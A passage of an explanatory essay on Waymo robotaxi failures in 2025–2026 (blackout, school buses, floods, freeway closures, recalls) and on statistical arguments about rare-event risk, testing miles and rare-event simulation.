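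Some of the cars first sent a request to a human assistant, who had to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these confirmations early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and cars stood still while they waited for an answer. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) describes videos of robotaxis blocking junctions with their hazard lights flashing. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, heard that some were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned Waymo's chief executive to have the cars removed. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

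A small team can normally serve a large fleet because the cars need help at different times. Suppose 1,000 cars share a team that can answer 40 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every 100 minutes, so ten arrive per minute and the team has plenty of time. In a blackout, each car sends one for every 20 minutes of driving, which would be 50 a minute if all the cars kept moving. The team can't keep up, so cars start to wait. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue stops growing when the cars that are still moving send only 40 a minute:

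moving cars = 40 × 20 = 800

waiting cars = 1,000 − 800 = 200

average wait = 200 / 40 = 5 minutes

The delays grow quickly if the cars need more help or the scenes take longer to understand:

| Situation | Minutes of driving per request | Answers per minute | Cars waiting | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 100 | 40 | Almost none | Seconds |
| Blackout | 20 | 40 | 200 | 5 minutes |
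| Cars need help twice as often | 10 | 40 | 600 | 15 minutes |
| Each answer also takes twice as long | 10 | 20 | 800 | 40 minutes |

Waymo has not published the real numbers, and the example leaves out some complications. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, who writes on the law of automated driving, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have had to free them in a particular order. He also speculates that the industry has poor systems for ranking and assigning requests when there are too many, which would make the delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

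The experts Axios interviewed suspected a different cause, the loss of mobile phone service during the blackout. Waymo later mentioned only the backlog, but both may have contributed. The cause affects the remedy, because adding assistants would not help a car that cannot reach them.

A company can prepare for such a surge by employing more assistants or reducing the number of requests. In the third row of the table, the team would have to be two and a half times as large to prevent a queue, and the extra people would have little to do on most days. Waymo chose to reduce requests. It now tells its cars about regional power failures so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews.

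This should help in the next blackout, but an earthquake or a large fire could cause problems for many cars at once that information about power cuts would not solve. The change also removes a human check. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often assistants had prevented mistakes, and Waymo gives no figure for that.

### What remote assistants have to do

Waymo's assistants do not steer. According to Axios, they send the car a signal about the safest action, and the car then typically proceeds. Robotaxi companies tend to describe this as advice. Koopman objects that the assistants are essential to safety, because the companies use human common sense to cover situations that the software was not trained for. He sets out four conditions for doing this safely:

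1. The car has to recognise that it needs help.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the request. The car may have passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The assistant needs enough time, and enough control over the car, to solve the problem. A company may forbid its staff to move a car remotely, for example.
4. The assistant's own mistakes have to be rare, because the car often can't catch them. If a car cannot tell whether a light is red, and the assistant wrongly answers that it is green, the car will drive into the junction.

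Koopman says that every robotaxi incident in the news is a failure of one of these conditions. That is true almost by definition, since any mistake a car makes on its own can count as a failure to ask for help. The list is more useful for finding where a particular safeguard failed. During the blackout, the cars requested help, perhaps too often, and the assistants did not have enough time to handle the requests. Waymo's recall reports on school buses, floods and work zones do not mention any request for help before the cars drove on.

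The blackout also gives some evidence on whether the help is optional. Under SAE J3016, the industry standard that sorts automated driving into levels, a Level 4 system must be able to bring itself to a safe state, while a Level 3 system relies on a human to take over. Smith had already argued that a Waymo car could be classed as Level 3 if it waits for an assistant by pausing in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not. The cars that stood in San Francisco's junctions needed an answer before they could continue, which supports Koopman. But without the number of requests, nobody outside Waymo can tell what share of the 7,000 crossings depended on a human.

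### School buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month, as NPR (2025) reported.

Waymo's engineers traced the behaviour to two parts of the software that worked badly together. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, gives the sequence:

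1. The car detected the bus and stopped, or began to.
2. While it waited, the software predicted what the bus and other road users were about to do.
3. If it calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, an older rule told the car to move on.
4. The car drove past with the bus's red lights still flashing or its stop arm still out.

The older rule was meant to keep robotaxis from holding up buses, and it had not caused this problem before. The problem began with a software release on 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September, and the first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. Separate tests of the rule and the new predictions could easily have missed the fault.

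Waymo corrected the ranking so that staying still for a school bus now takes priority over getting out of the way. It sent the change to all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and two weeks later decided on a formal recall. By then police had issued 12 citations for this behaviour, but no collisions had occurred.

Slashdot's *Waymo is Having a Hard Time Stopping For School Buses*, which summarises an article from The Verge, reports at least 24 violations in Austin since the start of the school year, at least four of them after the update. In one, on 19 January 2026, a robotaxi passed a bus with its stop arm out while children waited to cross. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road on school-day mornings and afternoons, according to Education Week (2026), and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025.

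On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished the repair. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March. That may reflect a real improvement, but few school buses were on the road during the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record the car and the police to act on it.

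NHTSA is also investigating a Waymo car that struck and injured a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. That accident did not appear to involve a school bus.

### Why retraining may not work at once

Developers usually correct a trained model's mistake by collecting examples of the situation, each with the correct response, and adjusting the model until it responds correctly. A school district tried to help Waymo do this with the district's buses, but the attempt did not work, according to a March 2026 Wired article that Koopman cites.

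He says nobody has settled why such retraining can fail. He guesses that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one large model learns to drive from examples, with fewer separately designed parts. This approach makes sophisticated behaviour easier to achieve, but if the model has learned something bad, engineers may struggle to work out which new examples would remove it.

The recall report suggests another explanation. In the autumn of 2025, the cars had already slowed or stopped for the buses, so the software had recognised them. More pictures of school buses would not correct a wrong prediction about what a bus will do next, or a rule with the wrong priority. Waymo's update addressed one way a car could end up passing a bus, and the later violations may have happened in another way. NHTSA's query is meant to find the causes.

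The model also has to learn fine distinctions from the new examples. Koopman points out that a stop sign on the side of a school bus applies only when it is extended. A crossing guard's paddle applies only when the guard holds it out. He wonders how a car would respond to a pupil with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. A model that learns to stop for all of these signs would obstruct traffic, which Waymo's older rule was meant to avoid.

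It is also hard to confirm that retraining has worked. Suppose a car still wrongly passes one stopped bus in 1,000. The chance that a test with 300 staged buses reveals no mistake is

0.999^300 ≈ 74%

Bringing this down to 5% takes about 3,000 staged buses. A school district can lend a company a few buses and a car park, but outside a simulator, only the fleet in service encounters that many stopped buses, and it does so with children around.

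### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, in San Antonio according to The Next Web (2026). The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Nobody was hurt. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covers 3,791 cars, describes the defect as slowing but not stopping for such water on faster roads.

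Unlike the classifier that labels a frozen road as dry, the software had identified at least a possible danger, but its response was too weak. Waymo does not explain why it programmed the cars this way. A plausible reason is that cameras and lidar detect the surface of the water but not its depth, and a car that stops for every large puddle on a fast road could be hit from behind. Slowing down is a reasonable compromise for shallow water but leaves the car in danger when the water is deep.

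Waymo restricted its cars' operational design domain on the same day, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This didn't require the software to judge water depth any better, but it works only where somebody can predict the flooding, so a burst main on a dry day would still be a problem. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy, and NHTSA reminded the company in its reply that it still had to describe the final one.

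### Freeway work zones

Waymo's cars drove into closed sections of freeway 13 times in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing a closed ramp and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until its cars and staff were better prepared for closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

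NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as software that failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or did both. Better recognition would solve only the first problem. A car with the second may detect the cones correctly and still drive between them.

Planning software often chooses between paths by giving each one a penalty and picking the lowest. Waymo has not described its planner in these terms, but invented numbers show how a wrong priority can arise. Suppose staying close to a merging truck has a penalty of 40 and crossing a line of cones has a penalty of 30. The car crosses the cones. Engineers can correct this by raising the penalty for cones to 100. But suppose the truck is about to hit the car, a collision has a penalty of 80, and the closed lane is empty. The car should now cross the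 cones, but the new penalty prevents it. The engineers have to find values that work in both situations and in many others they have not thought of.

One passenger's account fits the second cause. Elliot Slade told reporters that his car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge", where several lanes came together (The Washington Times, 2026). A passenger cannot see what the software is calculating, so his account is only a hint.

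Waymo stopped freeway driving again after the May incidents and decided on 8 June to recall the 3,871 cars that could use freeways without a driver. Popa (2026), in *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*, notes that the cars had passed flashing lights as well as signs and cones. The new software was supposed to recognise work zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car down if it may already be in one. It also improved how cars in work zones respond to emergency vehicles, and Waymo let its remote assistants do more to help a car that had driven into one. The cars began to return to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June the whole driverless fleet had the update.

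### California's ban and the November recalls

The problem returned in the autumn. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The last three entries seem to be the incident in which cars drove into a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, although *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates that incident to 5 November.

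In the same week, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Highway 280 in San Francisco, driving slowly in front of traffic to hold it back. A Waymo car tried to overtake them and briefly drove onto the shoulder before they blocked it. A human driver would understand that police cars spread across a freeway are there to stop anyone from passing. Waymo's software may have lacked that knowledge and treated them as slow vehicles to overtake, though Waymo has not confirmed this.

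California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesman says the incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed 18 May. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that it has taken effective action. The company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas that had them: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo had already halted freeway rides in California once that year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

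The June update did not fully fix the problem, and the counts do not show whether it helped. The cars entered closed lanes 13 times on three days in spring and 11 times in about 40 days in autumn. Comparing the two periods would require knowing how many freeway miles the fleet drove in each and how many closures it passed.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each covering what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns the closed lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them. On 30 November it was still working on a repair and keeping its cars off the freeways.

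The other recall concerns police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers adds that the fault was a failure to stay stopped. The software seems to have stopped applying the instruction once the officer was out of sight, much as Cruise's software lost track of a pedestrian it could no longer see clearly. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

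### Whether anyone could have foreseen this

Missy Cummings told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Smith calls the conditions unusual but foreseeable. A federal advisory committee had recommended planning for such emergencies in late 2024, and Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley had specifically mentioned overwhelmed remote assistants. Koopman would call many of these events edge cases, but he doesn't disagree with Cummings's point, because he uses the term for situations that are edge cases for the software even if the company could have foreseen them.

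Waymo had foreseen most of the situations. It had a rule for dark signals, its cars slowed for school buses and flood water, and road authorities had planned the Phoenix closures in advance. It usually failed to predict how its own software or staff would respond. Before the blackout, the company knew how many cars it had in San Francisco and how often they requested confirmation at dark signals, so it could have multiplied the two to estimate the number of requests in a citywide outage.

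The school-bus fault arose when a change to the predictions set off an old rule that had been harmless. Engineers cannot check every such combination in a large program, but passing a stopped school bus is an obvious danger to test for before any release, and a test in which the bus stayed still for long enough might have exposed the fault. A careful team could more easily have missed the officer who disappeared from view and the traffic break, since each depends on an unusual arrangement of people and vehicles.

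In Waymo's favour, it reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed lanes, its overall crash record is good, and it corrected or restricted the whole fleet within days or weeks of finding a problem. A company that fixes each fault after it first appears could defend learning from experience, as long as the first incidents are mild. That defence does not cover the closed lanes, because Waymo had known about them since April and had twice changed its cars or procedures in response, but still had 11 more incidents in October and November.

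## The argument that rare events make up most of the risk

Waymo found many of its faults on the road and then corrected them. How safe a fleet can become this way depends on how many kinds of dangerous situation exist. If there are a few hundred, its cars will soon encounter nearly all of them. If there are hundreds of thousands, each extremely rare, the cars will keep encountering new ones for as long as they drive.

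Koopman expects the second. He argued for it in a position paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, which he summarised in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), and he still holds this view in his 2026 essay on edge cases. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar point in a 2016 interview, which he reprints in *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes*. He said that driverless cars did very well in common situations and badly in unfamiliar ones.

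### The premises

The argument has five steps:

1. A car on public roads can meet many kinds of dangerous event, some of them far more often than others.
2. Developers find most kinds by meeting them, so they find and fix the common ones first.
3. The risk that remains therefore comes more and more from kinds that nobody has met yet.
4. There are so many of these that their combined risk is too high, although each one is very unlikely. This is the heavy tail.
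5. Fixing one rare kind removes almost none of the total.

Koopman concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never make a car acceptably safe. Improvement slows at some level of risk, which he calls a ceiling, and more of the same testing barely reduces the risk further.

The first three steps are hard to dispute, although engineers can also foresee some events without encountering them. The fourth is an empirical claim that might be false. Koopman's slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". The fifth step depends on how much a single repair covers.

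### Two fleets

A made-up example shows why the number of kinds of hazard matters. Fleet A faces 100 kinds and meets each once in a million miles. Fleet B faces 100,000 kinds and meets each once in a billion miles. Both meet one hazard every 10,000 miles on average, so their safety records look the same at first.

Each fleet now drives 10 million test miles and meets about 1,000 hazards. Engineers successfully fix every kind they find. Fleet A has met each of its kinds of hazard about ten times, and the chance that it has missed any is about 0.5%. Fleet B has met about 995 of its 100,000 kinds, so 99% of its risk remains. It needed ten times as many repairs as fleet A, but it has only gone from meeting a hazard every 10,000 miles to meeting one every 10,100.

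Koopman's own version uses larger numbers in the same proportions. It starts from one dangerous surprise per million miles, and after a billion miles of testing, the worse fleet has improved to one per 1.01 million miles.

Real hazards are unlikely to be all common or all rare. Suppose a fleet C has half of its risk from kinds like fleet A's and half from kinds like fleet B's. This is the share of the original risk that remains:

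| Test miles | Fleet A | Fleet B | Fleet C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 37% | 99.9% | 68% |
| 10 million | 0.005% | 99% | 50% |
| 100 million | Almost none | 90% | 45% |
| 1 billion | Almost none | 37% | 18% |

Fleet C's risk halves within 10 million miles, but the next 90 million miles remove only another five percentage points. A company that extrapolated from the early improvement would greatly overestimate how safe its car would become.

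The example assumes that every fix works, which is optimistic for both fleets. Waymo's cars kept passing school buses and entering closed freeway lanes after the first repairs. Fleet A would notice a failed repair within a few million miles because the hazard would come back, but Fleet B might drive a billion miles before noticing one.

### Estimating what is still unseen

A record of past hazards gives some indication of how many kinds have yet to appear. If most kinds in the record have occurred only once, there are probably many more to come, but if every kind has occurred several times, the record is probably almost complete.

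The Good-Turing estimate makes this precise. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes during the Second World War. It is:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events so far

The estimate works because we can treat any event in the record as if it came after all the others. The event would then have been new exactly when its kind occurs only once in the record. The share of such events therefore estimates how often the next event will be new.

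The formula gives the right answer for both fleets:

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Events in 10 million miles | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Kinds seen | 100 | 995 |
| Kinds seen exactly once | 0 | 990 |
| Good-Turing estimate | 0% | 99% |
| True chance that the next event is new | 0.005% | 99% |

The estimate has three weaknesses when engineers apply it to driving. It holds only if the next miles resemble the last ones, and they won't if the fleet moves to a snowy city. It also depends on how engineers sort events into kinds. If one car drives between cones in Phoenix and another does so near San Francisco, that may be the same fault or two different ones. Finally, the estimate doesn't account for how harmful each event is, so new kinds of events could cause most of the deaths even if the chance of one is only 1%.

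### How many miles without a death

Another approach counts only crashes, regardless of the kind of event behind them. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research organisation, calculated how much driving this would take. Using the 2013 American death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate was no higher.

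The figure follows from what statisticians call the rule of three. If the death rate per mile is r, the chance of driving n miles without a death is:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence, this chance has to be no more than 5%, because then a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would rarely have such a clean record. The chance falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so:

n = 3 / r = 3 / (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

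A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that distance. If one person dies during that time, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the fleet must drive 435 million miles.

That is the easiest of the three tests that Kalra and Paddock considered. For deaths and for reported injuries, of which there were 77 per 100 million miles, they calculated these distances:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
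|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than that of human drivers, if no death or injury occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The fleet's own rate to within 20%, if it is about as high as the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million |

They also point out that the human rate changes while the fleet is driving. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

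These calculations assume that the same system drives every mile. Suppose ten software versions each drive 27.5 million miles without a death. Their combined 275 million miles show that their average death rate was probably below the human rate. But passengers use only the latest version, and its 27.5 million miles show only that its death rate is probably below 10.9 per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

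Adding up miles across software versions makes sense if each version is at least as safe as the one before. That is usually a fair assumption, but Waymo's school-bus fault arrived with a new release. This is a problem for a company that learns from its failures, because each correction creates a version with no record of its own. The company can gather evidence about a version faster by changing the software less often, but then its cars drive with known faults for longer.

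### How ISO 21448 treats the unknown

ISO 21448 (2022), *Safety of the intended functionality*, is a car industry standard for dangers that arise when no part is broken. It sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. For a known hazardous scenario, such as low sun shining into a camera, the developer has to change the design, restrict where the car operates, or show by testing that the risk is acceptable.

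The developer has to search for unknown hazardous scenarios. The standard's methods include expert analysis, long road tests and randomised simulation. Once a scenario is known, engineers can deal with it. The developer then has to argue that the scenarios still undiscovered pose an acceptably low risk, and keep watching for new hazards after the cars are on sale.

To support that last argument, the developer sets a limit on the risk and decides how much testing is needed to show that the risk is below it. If the evidence consists of trouble-free miles, the rule of three applies again. Fleet B would fail such a test even if no one knew what the remaining 99,000 kinds of hazard were, because it still meets a hazard every 10,100 miles. The method works less well for hazards so rare that the whole test may include none of them.

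In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) object that industry standards emphasise reducing the risk from specifically identified hazards and retain assumptions made for vehicles with a human supervisor. The first objection applies less to ISO 21448 than to older standards, because ISO 21448 has a category for hazards that nobody has identified. But most of the concrete work it requires can begin only after someone finds the hazard.

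### What Waymo's record shows about injuries

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock had 1.3 million miles from Google's test cars to compare with their results. By June 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five areas. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. At those rates, its cars had about 180 injury crashes over that distance, 82% fewer than the 1,020 or so expected from human drivers.

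The human figure is adjusted upward because roughly a third of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without the adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. An independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes. For all crashes serious enough that a driver would normally report them to the police, the reduction was 68% overall but only 35% in San Francisco.

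This is strong evidence against one reading of the heavy-tail argument. Researchers can measure the combined effect of rare kinds of event without listing them. If 100,000 rare kinds together injured people often, those injuries would appear in the total, even if no two had the same cause. Waymo's total is low, and it includes every such injury on the streets Waymo covers.

Marcus was too pessimistic about at least one company. In 2023, after California allowed Cruise and Waymo to operate throughout San Francisco at all hours, he called expansion without a solution to edge cases "insane". Cruise's dragging accident that October was consistent with his warning. But Waymo went on to drive hundreds of millions of miles with far fewer injuries than human drivers cause, although nobody had solved edge cases.

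The figures have gaps where one would look for rare events. They cover only surface streets, so they exclude the closed freeway lanes. None of the five areas has much snow. The injury rate also doesn't count cases where a car passes a school bus or drives into flood water and nobody gets hurt.

A low average can also hide groups or situations in which the car does worse than a person would. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls these risk hot spots, and his examples include children and construction workers. Waymo's results are evidence against a hot spot for pedestrians in general, since its cars had seven crashes that injured a pedestrian where human drivers would have had about 93. Waymo does not publish separate rates for road workers or for children near school buses.

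### Deaths and rare disasters

There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo's cars had about three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. So few crashes make the estimate uncertain, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, is still 85% below the human figure. Because serious injuries and deaths share many causes, the death rate is probably lower too.

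Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, 271 million miles would produce about three deaths. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have no deaths over that distance about 5% of the time, so even a record of zero deaths would only just be significant.

The record includes the death of a man in San Francisco in January 2025, when a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph ran into vehicles waiting at a red light, one of them an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human figures also include deaths in which a driver was blameless. If this was the only death, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have had about a 20% chance of one death or none. In August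 2026, after the period covered by the data, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, as CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports.

The crash record provides almost no information about rare disasters. An event that occurs once in a billion miles and kills 20 people would add two deaths per 100 million miles, nearly twice the rate for human drivers. Yet a fleet would have about a three in four chance of driving 271 million miles without encountering the event. Koopman compares this to learning about a lottery from a million tickets, which probably don't include a grand prize.

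One car would rarely kill 20 people, but a faulty update or a cyberattack could affect thousands of cars at once, and stalled robotaxis could block an evacuation. Miles are a poor measure of experience with such events. If 1,000 cars each drive 100 miles during one earthquake, their company gains 100,000 miles of driving but experience with only one earthquake. Koopman warns companies not to neglect plans for hurricanes and earthquakes just because they haven't been through one.

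The fourth premise therefore combines two claims. The first is that many kinds of rare event together cause a lot of ordinary harm. Waymo's injury data are evidence against this on the streets where it currently drives. The second is that a few events too rare to appear in the data could do enormous harm, and no realistic amount of driving can rule that out.

### Human drivers have a tail too

Human drivers also meet situations they have never seen before, but much of the danger they cause has familiar sources. Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link alcohol to 41% of fatal crashes, distraction to 10% and tiredness to 2.5%, with some crashes counted in more than one group. A computer can avoid all three from the start.

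A robotaxi can therefore handle rare events worse than a person and still be much safer overall. Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries over some distance, 90 in common situations and 10 in rare ones. If robotaxis cut the common injuries to 2 but double the rare ones to 20, the total falls to 22, a reduction of 78%, and rare events make up 91% of the remaining injuries. Koopman's claim about the remaining risk and Waymo's claim about the total would then both be correct.

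Someone choosing between a robotaxi and an ordinary taxi should look at the total risk, while an engineer deciding what to work on next should look at the risk that remains. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of state highway safety offices, complains that people expect robotaxis to be flawless while accepting the human record. That is a good reason not to require that rare failures be eliminated before robotaxis may operate, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place.

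People seem to be better than automated systems at handling rare situations. Koopman once saw a person at the side of a road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed down because the scene felt risky, before he knew why. He then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, and worked out that it was pulling on a cable leash he could not see. If he had driven between them, he would have snagged the leash. He says in his 2018 abstract that an automated vehicle needs the same ability to detect that something surprising is happening, but a trained model that is confidently wrong lacks it.

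### Repairs that cover many events

The fifth premise is the weakest, because one repair can cover many kinds of event. Suppose each repair to fleet B's software handles 1,000 of its 100,000 rare kinds. The kinds then form 100 groups, and the fleet meets an event from each group about once in a million miles. This puts fleet B's engineers in the same position as fleet A's, and 10 million miles are enough to find nearly all the groups.

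Some repairs are broad, such as a rule that a car must not move after hitting something that might be a person. Others turn out narrower than their designers hoped, as Waymo's first change for closed freeways did.

Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, hopes for a model that can reason about situations it has never seen. He told Tech Brew in February 2026 that trying to collect every edge case doesn't work because new ones keep appearing. He said a 16-year-old with a new licence has seen very little but can work out what to do. In the same article, Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, said end-to-end models give cars more of this flexibility.

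Olson accepts most of Koopman's argument, including the very long tail of rare events. He rejects only the idea that each event needs its own training data. His company would benefit if he were right, and the article contains no test of how a model copes with events it wasn't trained on. In November 2026 one of Waymo's cars still tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic, a situation that most new drivers would probably have understood. That is one case at one company, so it shows only that the company's cars did not yet reason reliably on the road.

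Developers can also reduce the risk from rare events by learning from close calls. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, describe a developer who monitors unusual situations aggressively and responds to near misses before a similar case causes harm. If a hazard hurts someone once in a billion miles but causes 100 close calls for every injury, the fleet will have a close call every 10 million miles, though the developer still has to notice it. Koopman and colleagues add that this argument must account for edge cases that many cars meet at the same time, which leave no time to learn from the first.

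Remote assistants are also a broad fix, since one person can handle thousands of different situations, but they make mistakes. The NTSB is investigating a January 2026 case in Austin in which a Waymo car sent a remote assistant a question about a school bus, the assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, so the assistant was not the only person to get it wrong.

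Aviation is the usual example of an industry that became safe by learning from experience. Koopman says it would never have become so safe by waiting for planes to crash before fixing problems, but the history only partly supports him. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes how the Air Commerce Act of 1926 introduced pilot licences, aircraft certification and enforced traffic rules, and how the accident rate in the 1930s fell to about a tenth of the previous decade's. Crashes continued to drive improvements after that. If the new rules caused much of the fall in the accident rate, early aviation resembled fleet A, with a limited number of causes that general measures could address. An accident like Qantas Flight 72, by contrast, came from a combination of circumstances that nobody had listed. Such accidents can make up a growing share of the risk as an industry becomes safer.

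### Measuring the tail

Companies could use their own records to tell whether driving resembles fleet A or fleet B, by counting the new kinds of hazard that appear in each million miles. Fleet A encounters about 63 in its first million miles, 23 in its second and almost certainly none in its tenth. Fleet B encounters about 100 in its first and still encounters 99 in its tenth. A falling count would be good news, as long as the company drove in similar places and sorted events the same way throughout.

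Waymo's recalls are a very rough example. Its five recalls from December 2025 to November 2026 concerned school buses, flood water, freeway work zones, closed freeway lanes, and officers who direct traffic by hand. If the two freeway recalls count as one kind, three of the five recalls were of a kind that occurred once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next recall will be of a new kind is 60%. If they count as two kinds, the estimate is 100%. Five recalls are far too few for a reliable estimate, and recalls are not a random sample of what happens on the road.

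Outsiders can't do much better at present. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not how many miles they drive. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so the IIHS researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for any other company. A Good-Turing estimate would also require each company's list of hazards, including the ones that hurt nobody.

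## Simulating rare events before they happen

A simulator can safely cover the hundreds of millions of miles that a road test would need. But if it imitates ordinary traffic faithfully, dangerous events are as rare in the simulation as on the road. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reports 234 million simulated drives of 400 metres each on a two-lane highway. The measured crash rate implies about 37 crashes, so nearly all the computing went into uneventful drives.

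They needed about that many. The margin of error of a crash rate, at 90% confidence, is roughly:

margin of error = 1.645 / √(number of crashes)

Thirty crashes give a margin of 30%, and at 1.58 crashes per 10 million drives it takes 190 million drives to get them.

### Sampling danger more often

Importance sampling reduces this waste. Engineers make dangerous events more frequent in the simulation, and then correct the result by giving each occurrence a weight:

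weight = true probability / sampled probability

Suppose a truck drops its load in front of the car on one drive in a million. An ordinary simulation takes 100 million drives to produce about 100 such events. If the simulator makes the event happen on one drive in 100, 10,000 drives are enough. To correct for the higher rate, each event is given a weight of 1/1,000,000 divided by 1/100, or 1/10,000. The weights of the 100 events add up to 0.01, and dividing by 10,000 drives gives the true frequency, one in a million.

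The engineers want to know how often the car crashes, since they already knew how often trucks drop their loads. If the car hits the load in 20 of the 100 cases, this hazard causes 20 × 1/10,000 / 10,000 crashes per drive, or two in 10 million. This estimate depends on the true probability used in the weight. If trucks drop their loads ten times as often as the engineers assumed, the real crash rate is ten times as high, and more simulated drives won't reveal the mistake.

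Long drives are harder because a drive's weight is the product of the weights at every moment. Suppose a nearby driver has a 25% chance of braking at each moment, and the simulator raises it to 50%. Each moment then multiplies the weight by 0.5 if the driver brakes and by 1.5 if not. After 20 moments, the weight can range from about one in a million to about 3,300. A handful of drives can then dominate the average, so the simulator should alter the driver's behavior as little as possible.

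*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, from 2018, already applied this kind of method to whole driving systems. It also explains why to estimate the probability of danger instead of trying to prove the software correct, since a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck breaks a rule but may be doing the right thing.

### Dense reinforcement learning

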